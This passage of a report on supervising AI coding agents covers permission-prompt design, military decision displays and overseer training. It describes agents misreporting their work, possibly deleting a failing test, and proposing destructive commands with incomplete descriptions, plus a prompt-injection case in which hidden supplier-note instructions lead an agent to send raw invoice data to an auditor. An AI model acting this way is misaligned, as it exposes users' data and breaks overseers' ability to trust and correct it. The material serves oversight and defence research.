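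Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into checking which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. The first two parts probably take longer as the person adds robots, so the interaction time measured with one agent will be too short for four. Neglect time also depends on the person. Users in Olsen and Wood's experiments redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, and gave short commands when they did not trust a robot to manage a longer one. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. The larger the difference, the further the person's fan-out falls below what is possible.

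For oversight, the formula's most serious omission is the quality of the decisions. If the developer cut each three-minute check to 30 seconds, her fan-out would rise from 4 to 19, and at three seconds it would be 181. The formula has no term for the dangerous commands she would approve at that speed, so a company that used fan-out as a target would reward her for approving commands without reading them.

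Experiments with coding agents can have a similar gap. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for running several coding agents. Participants completed more work in less time with the interface and expected to comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents in future. The researchers checked that the changes participants reported were in the code, but this light check of completion did not measure how many errors participants caught.

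The effect of a wait also depends on what happens if nobody answers. When the drones' operators stayed silent for 30 seconds, the weapons fired. Another agent might ask to empty the message queue while the developer is busy answering the question about time zones. If the system treats her silence as refusal, she will lose a few minutes, but if it treats silence as consent, her customers could lose their password resets.

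## What should the screen show, and when should it slow the person down?

An overseer who returns to one agent after dealing with three others may remember little about its task, so she has to decide largely from what is on the screen. A typical permission prompt shows a command and a sentence or two that the agent wrote about it. Designers of military displays have worked on a similar problem for decades, and some started from the decisions people had to make instead of the data the equipment produced.

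### Designing from the hard judgements

*Display Design for Navy Landing Signal Officers* (Thordsen, 1998) calls this approach decision-centred design. Landing signal officers, who guide planes onto aircraft carriers, usually have 3 to 10 seconds to make a decision, and often only 1.5 to 3 seconds for a critical one. Another plane arrives within a minute.

Thordsen's team interviewed experienced officers to find their critical judgements, then made a table with a row for each judgement. The columns listed the cues the officers used, what made the judgement hard, what remained uncertain and which mistakes were likely. The designers used the cues to decide what to display and what they could leave out. They used the difficulties and likely mistakes to identify where officers needed the most help.

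The team also learned that the officers judged planes mainly by eye and often stepped aside for a better view, where they could no longer see their displays. So it proposed a display for one eye, with a clear centre and the information around the edge. Instructors accepted the design, but Thordsen does not report testing whether it improved officers' decisions.

The developer's message queue could have a row in such a table. She has to judge whether the queue holds anything customers still need. This is hard because the command names the queue but not its contents, and she may mistakenly believe the agent's description of them. The cue she needs is a count of the waiting messages by type.

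Klinger, Andriole and colleagues (1993), in *Designing for Performance*, did test a screen designed this way. Its users were weapons directors, who guide fighter planes from the US Air Force's airborne radar aircraft. The directors tended to lose track of the battle when they looked away from the radar picture to find a switch or a plane's details. The new screen therefore put a menu beside the picture and circled the most threatening aircraft in red and the most valuable friendly aircraft in green.

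Seventeen directors fought simulated battles of three and a half hours with both the old screen and the new one. They had an average of 1,180 hours on the old screen and four and a half hours of training on the new one, yet an expert who did not know which screen they were using rated their performance more than 25% higher with the new one. With the new screen, they also shot down more enemy aircraft and kept them further from friendly ones. They reported a higher workload with it, which Klinger and colleagues put down to unfamiliarity. The researchers had dropped one director who seemed unwilling to learn the new screen, which may have slightly inflated its results.

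The first three people to try the menu saw no value in it. The designers then cut the number of buttons and made the pointer enter the menu at the same place each time, and later testers accepted it. Overseers' first opinions of a new prompt may be just as unreliable, so designers should also measure what people catch with it.

### The Navy's TADMUS display

The best-known test came from TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress), a research programme the US Navy set up after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who decide together how to respond to approaching aircraft.

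Earlier analysis found that 87% of the information these officers exchanged while sizing up a situation involved matching what they saw to something familiar, and another 12% involved building a story to explain it. In simulator tests with the existing displays, experienced officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether a plane was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a plane whatever they learned later.

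To help officers recognise what a plane was doing, the new display plotted its height and distance over time, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's weapons. Officers didn't have to remember a plane's earlier height to see that it was descending towards the ship. Another panel listed the planned responses to that kind of target, when to take each one, and which ones the crew had already taken.

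To support story-building, a panel called the "basis for assessment" listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a plane, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept that assessment. For example, calling a plane a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, which the officer could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look. The designers deliberately filtered little of the data and left the decisions to the officers.

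Eight expert teams each ran four simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft. They used their usual displays in all four and also had an early version of the new display in two.

| What the researchers measured | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical aircraft and ships identified | More early and midway through a mission, no difference late |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More |
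| Aircraft warned, or tracked with a targeting radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer per minute |
| Share of talk that concerned critical aircraft and ships | No reliable difference |

Observers who checked once a minute found the officers using the display 66% of the time. The officers rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7 but found the mostly text panels harder to use. They disliked a panel of coloured squares that showed how closely a plane matched known threats, and the designers dropped it.

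The results suggest that such a display helps experts grasp a busy situation sooner, while they still have more options. They are much weaker evidence that it would have saved the airliner, because they do not include how often teams fired on harmless aircraft. The value of taking more defensive action, like that of a higher catch rate, depends on how many false alarms come with it. Officers thought the basis for assessment would help prevent mistaken attacks, but the results don't show whether it would.

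The scoring of defensive actions also has a weakness, because it used a modified version of an index on which getting raters to agree had been a major challenge, according to Johnston, Paris and Smith in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. The researchers did not test the panels separately, so nobody can say how much of the benefit came from support for recognition and how much from support for story-building. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) add in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

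### Four ways to show an agent's request

A similar experiment with AI agents counted both kinds of error. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless unless the overseer knows what came before. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

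Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad. Each person used one of four screens:

- a short description of the action;
- the description plus the exact details of the command;
- all of this plus the user's original instructions and a full log in time order;
- the same facts as the third screen, with the instructions quoted, the relevant events linked, and one sentence stating the combined effect.

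The d′ values below follow from the two rates beside them.

| Screen | Bad requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s | 1.3 |
| Exact command | 57% | 10% | 23 s | 1.4 |
| Instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 s | 1.6 |
| Same facts, organised | 76% | 14% | 33 s | 1.8 |

People with more information also refused more harmless requests, so part of the gain came from a greater readiness to refuse. If the people with the short description had refused 14% of harmless requests, they would have caught about 57% of the bad ones, based on their d′. The rise from there to 76% reflects a better ability to tell bad requests from harmless ones.

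Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The difference between the last two screens could be chance, since the estimate ranged from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 more. When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the organised screen and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short for such cases, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

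Bad requests were also far more common than they would be in ordinary work. If 100 of 10,000 requests were bad and refusal rates stayed the same, people using the organised screen would correctly refuse about 76 bad requests and needlessly refuse about 1,400 good ones. More likely, they would become more willing to approve requests and would catch fewer bad ones.

### Rewriting one prompt

Suppose the agent working on the duplicate order confirmations asks to run this command:

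`redis-cli -h mq-1 DEL outgoing`

Redis is a program that many websites use to hold queues. The command deletes the queue named `outgoing` from the server `mq-1`. Below the command, the agent has written, "Clears the duplicate confirmations from the mail queue." This description is true but badly incomplete, because the command also deletes everything else in the queue.

A better prompt would add five facts.

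| Question | What the prompt shows | How the system finds out |
|---|---|---|
| What will change? | Deletes all 3,000 messages waiting on the live mail server: 2,860 receipts, 80 order confirmations and 60 password resets | Reads the queue just before it shows the prompt |
| Can it be undone? | No. The nightly backup leaves out this queue | Checks the backup settings |
| Where will data go? | Nowhere: the command sends nothing | Examines the command and its target |
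| What did you ask for? | "Stop customers getting every order confirmation twice" | Copies her message word for word |
| What is unexpected? | You expected about 40 messages, and 2,920 of these are not order confirmations | Compares the queue with a note she made when she accepted the plan |

The answers run to about 50 words, too many to read in three seconds, so the prompt starts with the deletion, the number of messages and the live server. Many people will read only that part. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they skimmed permission requests, and a quarter said they focused on the command or title.

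Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people refuse a single action or a whole approach separately. If the developer can only say no, the agent may try to empty the queue with a different command. She needs one button to forbid clearing the queue at all and another to ask for a command that deletes only the 40 duplicates.

### What the system must work out for itself

All five answers have to come from the system that runs the agent or from the user's own words. Agents' reports on their work often contain false claims, so a prompt that the agent fills in could repeat the mistake the overseer is supposed to catch. In the same survey, 62.6% of practitioners said they had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

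The reason for running the command can still come only from the agent. The prompt can include that reason if it appears last and is labeled as written by the agent and unchecked.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor of this kind. It recorded the agent's commands, their details and their effects, and never used the agent's own account of what it did. It also tracked which files the agent made from which others, so it could trace `report.csv` to the raw invoices. An approval covered only the exact action on the screen, so any later change required a new check.

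The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. Of the 80 violations that could be recognized only from earlier steps, it caught 69 with the user's instructions and 30 without them. Removing the instructions also raised the number of false alerts from 5 to 15. A general warning that an action is "sensitive" is therefore a poor substitute for the overseer's own words. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80. These were scripted tests, and a real company's tools may leave larger gaps in the record.

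The monitor could also return "unknown". If it can't read the backup settings, the prompt should show that, because a person could mistake a blank space or a guess for good news. Under the researchers' strictest setting, which blocked every action marked "unknown", agents completed only 77% of their harmless tasks when part of the record was missing. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person instead and stating what is missing.

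*Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997), however, lists "pre-processed data" among the ways information technology can interfere with expertise. A count of 60 password resets is pre-processed data, and it would hide one strange message among the 60 that someone who knows the shop might spot in the list. The developer should therefore be able to open the queue from the prompt, which would also let her catch a mistake in the count. Nobody has yet tested how often people notice when a monitor's summary is wrong.

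### What explanations do to reliance

Explanations have often failed to help people follow an AI system's good advice and reject its bad advice, as designers had hoped they would. Two papers from 2023 help explain why. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. How often people followed wrong advice depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much a good answer paid. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't.

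Both papers were about advice, but the later results on agents mostly fit them. The organised screen helped people in part because they could check the screen's statement against the events. The persuasive explanations in the 2026 experiment on AI predictions gave people arguments instead of something to check, and people followed more wrong predictions. By this standard, the line of test output showing 40 passes is a good explanation, and a paragraph on how thoroughly the agent tested its work is a bad one.

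Even an explanation that people can check may leave them overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new layout of agents' records helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' own experiment, confidence matched accuracy better on the organised screen than on any other. The results may differ because the tasks were different, but designers can't assume that a screen that helps people work faster also helps them judge their own accuracy.

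### The dispute over speed

The rewritten prompt is meant to make the danger obvious at a glance. Mitchell and colleagues would say that this is necessary but not enough. In a position paper based on other people's experiments, they argue that routine decisions bring out fast thinking and that people do not easily switch to slow thinking mid-task, so the system has to make them switch. Besides the measures described earlier, such as questions at high-stakes moments, they suggest letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's output. They doubt that better explanations can solve the problem, because people rarely study each detail and using explanations well takes abilities that they believe long use of agents weakens.

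Naturalistic researchers such as Klein prefer to build on the strategies that skilled people already use, partly because people accept such help more readily. Klein also lists excessive procedures and required formal analyses among the barriers to expertise. A landing signal officer with two seconds left, for example, has no time to answer a question about his assumptions.

The two sides partly agree. TADMUS included a panel for weighing evidence, which officers valued when the data conflicted and they had time. Roth and colleagues conclude from their review of the main models that decisions can come from intuition, deliberation or both. Mitchell and colleagues want friction at chosen points rather than at every prompt. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an overseer facing a prompt most needs a push to think harder or a clearer view of the facts.

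### What happens when people have to wait or answer first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to wait before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to answer first, and others saw it only if they asked. All three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking. The experiment did not involve urgent decisions.

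Having people answer before seeing the AI's answer looks less useful when they are in a hurry. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, it took longer and did not clearly improve accuracy. Studies of rare targets have had mixed results on whether a forced delay helps.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took twice as long with the organised screen as with the short description, and caught far more. But they took longer still with the log, which held the same facts, and did no better. Extra time seems to help more when people spend it examining evidence than when they spend it piecing the evidence together. Nobody forced these people to wait, so this is only indirect evidence about forced pauses.

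We would expect the same from the curve of accuracy over time, since waiting barely helps when the facts are not on the screen. A compulsory pause at `DEL outgoing` would mostly give the developer time to reread the same few words.

Pauses also take time and annoy people. Many users already turn permission prompts off, and a wait at every prompt would give them another reason to do so. But Anthropic estimates that about eight in a thousand actions are irreversible, so a 30-second pause on those alone would add only about four minutes per thousand actions.

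### When to slow the person down

Recognition is the better basis for stopping an agent, because an experienced overseer's sense that something is odd is fairly good evidence of a problem, and a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes. The stop button should therefore work at once, without a confirmation box or a request for reasons. If the work is unsafe to halt halfway, as with a database migration, the button should show the next safe stopping point instead.

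Approval needs more care, because a sense that nothing is wrong is weak evidence that a command is safe. Most approvals still don't justify a pause. The developer can rely on recognition and correct the occasional mistake later if the command is familiar, its target is on the screen, and git can restore whatever it changes.

Slowing the reviewer down is worthwhile when the action is irreversible, sends data somewhere new or departs from what she expected, provided there is something for her to look at. "Are you sure?" is a poor prompt because she can answer it from habit. The prompt could instead keep the approve button inactive until she opens the list of messages, or ask her to type how many password resets it contains. Either would make her look at the relevant evidence, though people can learn to do this without thinking if they have to do it often.

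She should not have to decide when the facts are missing. The system can hold the action while it or the agent finds out what the queue contains.

Answering first fits best at plan approval, where the reviewer has several minutes and answers once for the whole task. Before opening the agent's outline, she could write down which files she expects it to change, which systems it should leave alone and roughly how many messages are waiting. This is the slow thinking that Mitchell and colleagues ask for, and it gives her something to check later prompts against. When the agent asks to empty the queue hours later, while three other agents wait for her, she can see in a second or two that the queue holds 3,000 messages when she expected about 40.

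## How can overseers be trained?

The developer expects about 40 messages because she knows how the shop's software works. A colleague who joined last month wouldn't know how many to expect, and might not know that password resets go through the same queue. If he learned only from his own approvals, he could take years to catch up, because nearly all the commands he sees are harmless and some of his mistakes will never be discovered. In training, he would need to see many bad commands in a short time and find out promptly whether he had judged them correctly.

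### Why lessons in comparing options did little

Courses in decision making used to teach a general procedure of listing the options, scoring each on the same criteria and choosing the one with the highest total. Klein cites reviews that found many failed attempts to teach this, and studies in which people who followed no system did better than people trained in the procedure. Army staffs were supposed to consider several courses of action, but they usually thought of one plausible plan and added a few "dummy" ones to satisfy the rule. An overseer who had to record two alternatives before every approval would probably do the same.

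Klein's explanation is convincing, though he was recommending a rival approach to the Army and so had a reason to dwell on these failures. Scoring options on a grid takes more time than people have. The procedure is also the same for every job, so newcomers who learn it learn nothing about their own job, such as the fact that the queue holds password resets.

Klein doesn't want trainers to teach recognition as a procedure either, since people already decide that way, but beginners don't yet know what to recognise. Trainers therefore start with the hardest judgements in a particular job. For each one, they find out which cues experts use, what experts expect to happen next and which surprises experts take seriously. For example, an overseer judging whether an agent can safely delete the contents of a folder could check which programs read files from it. She might also expect a clean-up of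 temporary files to remove a few hundred small ones, so a clean-up that would free 18 gigabytes should make her stop.

### Drawing out what experts can't explain

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed the neonatal nurses who recognised infections before blood tests detected them. They asked about particular babies, much as Klein's team had asked fire commanders about particular fires. A nurse who can't state her rule can often remember what she saw on a certain night and what made her call a doctor. Kahneman and Klein note that a few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a newcomer relying on general medical knowledge could have misread them. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a course for new staff.

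The nurses' cues have better support than the fire commanders' reasons, because a test could eventually show whether a baby was infected. But people tend to remember the suspicions that proved right, so interviews alone can't show how often the same cues appear in healthy babies.

A software team could use the same method. A senior developer may say only that she looks for anything risky when asked how she judges commands, but she can describe the last command she refused in detail, including what was on the screen, what she noticed first and what a new colleague would have missed. *Decision Skills Training*, written by the company Klein Associates for wildland fire agencies in the United States, recommends such reviews after near misses and other difficult incidents, but says they have little value for routine work. It suggests asking which cues people should have noticed sooner and how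 their understanding of the situation changed.

### ShadowBox

Experts are scarce, and many of them teach badly. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York City's fire department, devised a way for trainees to learn from experts who aren't in the room. He wanted to prepare officers for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe the steps:

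1. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points.
2. At each point they rank a set of options, typically three to six. The options can be actions, but also goals to put first, cues to watch or information to look for.
3. They write their reasons in a small box, which forces them to choose what matters most and gives the method its name.
4. They see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. If the experts could not agree, they also see the minority view.
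5. They write down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

Trainees enjoy finding out whether they matched the panel, but Klein and Borders think trainees learn mostly from comparing their reasons with the panel's. The method has had three tests.

| Trainees | Training | Result | Same scenarios without the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 newly promoted fire lieutenants | Four scenarios in one day, with discussion led by Hintze | Score of 86.9 on the last scenario | 73.6 |
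| About 60 Marines | Four scenarios on paper in three hours, with no discussion | Agreed with the experts' first choice 46% of the time on the first scenario and 59% on the last | 44% on the last |
| 30 Army lieutenants | The same four scenarios on a tablet, in 47 minutes on average | Agreement rose from 48% to 58% | Not tested |

Klein and Borders describe the gains in the last two tests as 28% and 21%, which are relative increases. By the end, the Marines agreed with the experts on about one more decision in eight, and the soldiers on one more in ten.

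The Marines provide the best evidence, because those who worked through the scenarios without seeing the experts' answers did not improve, which suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the gain. Of the 29 Marines who saw the answers, 20 improved and eight got worse. All 29 were at one base and about half of the comparison group was at another, but the comparison group's scores did not differ reliably between the two bases. Hintze's result is harder to interpret, because he did not account for the lieutenants' starting scores.

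All three tests measured agreement with experts, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how this translates into performance on the job. The Marines' scenarios were about dealing with civilians in places such as Iraq. The researchers began with eight experts and dropped five whose answers did not give priority to winning civilians' trust. This was sensible, because those five had long combat experience but had seldom worked cooperatively with civilians. But it meant that the score partly measured how far trainees adopted the view the researchers had used to choose the panel. Klein and Borders also had a commercial interest, because both worked for ShadowBox LLC, the company behind the training.

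Experience in other jobs suggests what to ask overseers in training. When social workers in child protection chose between actions, they all tried to follow the guidelines, so their answers revealed little about their skill. The most skilled differed much more from the rest when they chose which cues to watch. Similarly, an exercise that asks only "approve or refuse?" may show that an overseer knows the company's policy, but not whether she knows what to look for. In petrochemical plants, ordinary operators dealt with alarms as they arose, much like an overseer who thinks her job is to answer prompts, while the best operators anticipated problems before there were clear symptoms.

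### Practice against the clock

ShadowBox gives trainees time to write out their reasons, whereas players of a tactical decision game must decide within three to five minutes. The materials can be as simple as a map and a page of text describing, say, a wildfire and a sudden change of wind. Players give the orders they would give in that situation, then explain their reasons and compare them with other people's.

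Klein Associates used these games and four other exercises to train about 30 Marine squad leaders for a few hours a week over three and a half months. The Marines rated the training 2.68 out of 3 for usefulness, and independent raters saw a sharp improvement in their decisions after the first exercise. However, the trainers reported these results themselves and had no untrained group for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the format.

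Trainees' ratings of their training can also be misleading. Baxter, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *Leveraging Commercial Video Game Technology to Improve Military Decision Skills*, had seven Marines play paper games and another seven play a computer simulation of similar battles. The simulation group was less bored and keener to continue, and students thought the simulation taught them more about terrain. But on a test of how well their plans allowed for terrain, the paper group averaged 2.4 out of 5 and the simulation group 1.7. Overall scores tended to fall in both groups, perhaps because the students were tired. With so few people, this is weak evidence, but a company probably doesn't need an elaborate simulator to start training its overseers.

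The US Army developed a stricter form of timed practice after its researchers read Soviet chess manuals. Soviet trainers, like other trainers, taught the principles of good play, but they also set exercises that turned those principles into habits. *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* (Shadrick and Lussier, 2004) describes a trial of this idea with 24 captains. The captains watched a short film of a battlefield problem and listed everything a commander should consider before deciding. An instructor then led a discussion, and the captains compared their lists with about 16 points chosen by a panel of experts. Over seven problems, the time for writing the list fell from 15 minutes to three, yet the average number of the experts' points that each captain listed rose from 6.2 on the first problem to 10.3 on the last.

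The captains scored their own lists, but an expert who checked them confirmed between 82% and 93% of the points they had claimed. A more serious weakness is that the study had no comparison group and gave everyone the problems in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier, though experts thought they were about equally hard. The score also counted relevant points without penalizing irrelevant ones, so an overseer trained this way might learn to find something worrying in every request, which would raise her false-alarm rate along with her catch rate.

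In a follow-up, *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*, Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz (2007) gave three other problems of the same kind to 143 officers without training them first. Lieutenants listed 31% of the experts' points, while captains and more senior officers listed 38% or 39%. Officers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan listed 40%, compared with 33% for the others, so the score reflects real experience to some extent. The captains from the first study, none of whom had served in either war, scored higher than the captains in the follow-up who had. But the captains in the first study had been coached, had a list of general principles beside them and worked on different problems, so the comparison overstates the training's effect.

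Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, find "scant evidence" that decision games develop the underlying mental skills, and leave open whether the benefits carry over to combat. They recommend starting beginners on cases where experts agree and introducing disputed ones later. They also note that experts may agree more easily on what a person should not do than on the best action. The difficulty of agreeing on the best action is less of a problem for overseers than for commanders, because much of an overseer's job is recognising what not to approve.

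### Drills in recognition

Another approach trains people to recognise a situation without having them act on it. Fadde (2013), in *Accelerating the Acquisition of Intuitive Decision-Making through Expertise-Based Training (XBT)*, tried it with a college baseball team. Players watched videos of a pitcher, which went black around the moment he released the ball, and had to identify the type of pitch and predict where it would go. Fadde paired players whom the coaches had ranked next to each other in ability, then assigned one of each pair to the videos and the other to extra batting practice. Over the season, the video group had the higher batting average.

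This is stronger evidence than agreement with a panel, because the players did better in real games. But it comes from one team and from a task with perfect feedback, since a batter always finds out where the ball went. Fadde used a looser version with trainee teachers. They watched one- to two-minute classroom videos, wrote down anything worth raising with the teacher, and then compared their notes with those of three experienced educators.

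Permission prompts would suit this kind of drill. A trainer could show a command for three seconds, hide it and ask which folder or server it would change. The next command might differ by one space. Trainees could do dozens in ten minutes and see the correct answer after each. The drill would teach them to read the target first, but they would have to learn what each folder or server contains some other way.

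Bursts of practice with many targets and feedback may also counter the habit of approving everything. When Wolfe and colleagues tested such bursts in 2007, people caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the practice lowered the amount of evidence they needed before objecting.

The overseer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2 and a cutoff of 3.30, stops 10 of the 100 bad actions in every 10,000 and about five harmless ones. If a burst of practice lowers her cutoff to 2, she will stop 50 of the bad ones and about 225 harmless ones, although her ability to tell them apart has not changed. Stopping 40 more bad actions and 220 more harmless ones is worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is usually the case when nobody can undo the action.

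The effect of practice may fade quickly. In a small coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one correctly completed task seemed to undo the caution that a visible failure had created. If practice wears off in the same way, five minutes each morning would work better than an hour each quarter.

### Learning to doubt the first explanation

Recognition drills don't help much when an overseer has already settled on a wrong explanation. Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson developed training for this problem, which Klein says teaches officers to consider other explanations and to notice when they are explaining away too much. In one exercise, the trainer announces that an infallible crystal ball has shown the officer's explanation to be false, and the officer must find another that fits the same facts.

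Suppose an agent reports that a test failed because the network was slow, and the trainee accepts this. In the crystal ball exercise, the trainee must then assume that this explanation is wrong and look for another. The trainee may remember that ten minutes earlier the agent edited the file that the test checks. Klein gives no results for the training. An evaluation of it would have to include true explanations as well as false ones, because people who had only learned to doubt every explanation would also catch more errors.

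Fire services have tried a shorter version that people can use while they work. According to Wildfire Today, a news site about wildland fires, trainers taught commanders to ask themselves at each decision point what they were trying to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits justified the risks. The commanders then dealt with a house fire, a traffic collision and a shop fire in virtual reality. The training changed how experienced commanders made decisions, but that doesn't necessarily mean they made them better. The second question is probably the most useful for an overseer, because she can then check the result against what she expected.

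*Decision Skills Training* includes an exercise that tests such expectations. A leader gives orders and explains their purpose. The trainer then announces an unexpected event. The leader writes down how the team will react, and the team members write down what they would really do. The answers usually differ, which surprises everyone. With an agent, the overseer can predict what it will do if an unrelated test fails, and the trainer can check by running it on a copy of the system and making the test fail. An overseer who predicted that the agent would report the failure may find that it deleted the test. She would learn about the agent and about how to write her instructions.

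### What routine drills leave out

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. The Patriot is a largely automated air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects and recommends or carries out attacks. It had classified both planes as missiles.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, argues that crews trusted the system too readily and that their training had consisted largely of set drills. Such drills teach a crew to operate the equipment quickly but give little practice in recognising when it is wrong, which is the main reason for having a person supervise it. Training was only one of several causes of the incidents. The system's classification rules were also at fault, and the Tornado's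 identification signal had probably failed.

A company could easily repeat the mistake with agents. A typical introduction shows new staff how to write a request, read a plan and approve a command, using examples that all go well. Shane Mueller, Klein and Robert Hoffman have proposed tutorials that teach people where an AI system tends to fail, with examples. For a coding agent, these might include a claim to have read files it never opened, or a command that goes beyond what the user agreed to.

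The experiment by Jones and colleagues gives some reason to think this could work, because people who saw the correct answers learned within five questions whether to trust an assistant. Real agents are harder to learn about, because each one is usually right but occasionally wrong. The trainees in the trials described above were firefighters, soldiers, Marines, athletes and teachers, so applying the trials' methods to overseeing agents is an extrapolation.

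### A sample exercise: the full disk

This exercise, including the panel's answers, is invented and follows the ShadowBox format. A real panel would consist of people who run the system in question.

**Situation.** The shop's sales report runs at six o'clock and needs 20 gigabytes of free disk space. The trainee has asked an agent to free enough space for it. The agent has emptied the temporary folder, which leaves 5 gigabytes free. At 5:40 it asks to run this command:

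`find /srv/shop/uploads -type f -mtime +365 -delete`

It explains: "Removes stale uploads that nobody has used for a year. Frees about 18 GB." The trainee knows the folder holds photographs that customers send in for printing on mugs.

**First decision point.** The trainee has one minute to rank four things to check and write down why.

| What to check | Panel's rank | Panel's reasons |
|---|---|---|
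| Whether the shop still needs the old photographs | 1 | The command goes by when a file last changed, not when anyone last used it. A photograph doesn't change, even if the customer orders the same mug every month. |
| Whether a backup includes this folder | 2 | With a good backup, a mistake costs an hour. Without one, the photographs are gone. |
| How many files the command would delete | 3 | Running it without `-delete` would list them, but the number can't show whether customers need them. |
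| Whether the disk is really that full | 4 | It probably is, but that doesn't make these files safe to delete. |

At the second decision point, the trainee learns that customers can reorder any mug from the past five years and that the backup leaves out this folder. Old server logs take up 22 gigabytes, and compressing them would free most of that. It is now 5:45, and he has two minutes to rank four responses.

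| Response | Panel's rank | Panel's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and have the agent compress the old logs | 1 | This should free enough space, and anyone can uncompress the logs later. |
| Refuse, and run the report tomorrow | 2 | A late report is a nuisance, but nobody loses anything. |
| Refuse, and have the agent move the old photographs to another disk | 3 | The files survive, but reorders will fail until someone tells the shop's software where they are. |
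| Approve | 4 | It destroys customers' photographs to meet a deadline that can move. |

One expert, in the minority, would wait and run the report tomorrow, because the agent proposed a bad command while trying to meet the deadline and might take another shortcut with the logs, such as deleting them. Waiting would also give the trainee time to read the next command properly.

For comparison, the trainee writes down what the panel noticed that he missed. Many trainees will probably have accepted the word "stale" and overlooked the difference between a file nobody has changed and one nobody has used.

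Trainees also need a harmless case that looks much the same. The agent might ask to run `find /srv/shop/tmp -type f -mtime +7 -delete`, where the folder holds only leftover files that the shop's software can recreate, so the trainee should approve. Without such pairs, a trainee could get full marks by refusing every command that contains `delete`. The pairs also let the trainer measure both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, as an employer can later do with planted cases in real work.

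As in the Army's course, the trainer could shorten the time limit over several exercises, but it should stay long enough for people to do the checks. Nobody can find out in three seconds whether a backup exists, so a three-second limit would train people to guess.

### Who counts as an expert?

Most of the panel's reasons about the full disk depend on how the `find` command works and what the shop keeps, so they would still hold with a different agent. An exercise on whether an agent's silence means that it read every file would go out of date sooner, because the answer differs from model to model and nobody has much experience with a new model.

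Biggs and Anderson discuss a similar difficulty with drone warfare, where some of the foremost experts may have gained their experience in the Russia-Ukraine war. They accept that very little experience may qualify someone as an expert in a new field, and that the definition will vary with the scenario. This is realistic, but it lets trainers choose experts who share their views, as the ShadowBox researchers did when they dropped five of their eight experts.

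Choosing the heaviest users of agents would be no better, since experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. A safer method is to test candidates on cases with known outcomes and choose those who catch the bad ones without refusing the good ones. This applies Larrick and Feiler's standard for expertise, which is superior performance that a person can repeat.

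Such cases are easier to obtain in software than in warfare, because a trainer can run the command on a copy of the shop and see which files disappear. For questions like this, the trainer can use the result instead of the panel's opinion. The panel is still needed for judgements that can't be settled by testing on a copy, such as which check to make when there is time for only one, or how much a late report matters.

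Some training cases will go out of date sooner than others. Cases about commands and the shop's data remain useful until the shop changes. Cases about an agent's habits should come from recent records, and the trainer should rerun them whenever the developer adopts a new model. If the new model no longer makes the mistake, the old case teaches people to look in the wrong place. The soldiers finished four ShadowBox scenarios in under an hour, so overseers could take a refresher after each major release. Writing the cases and collecting the experts' reasons would take much longer, and small companies may have to share the material.

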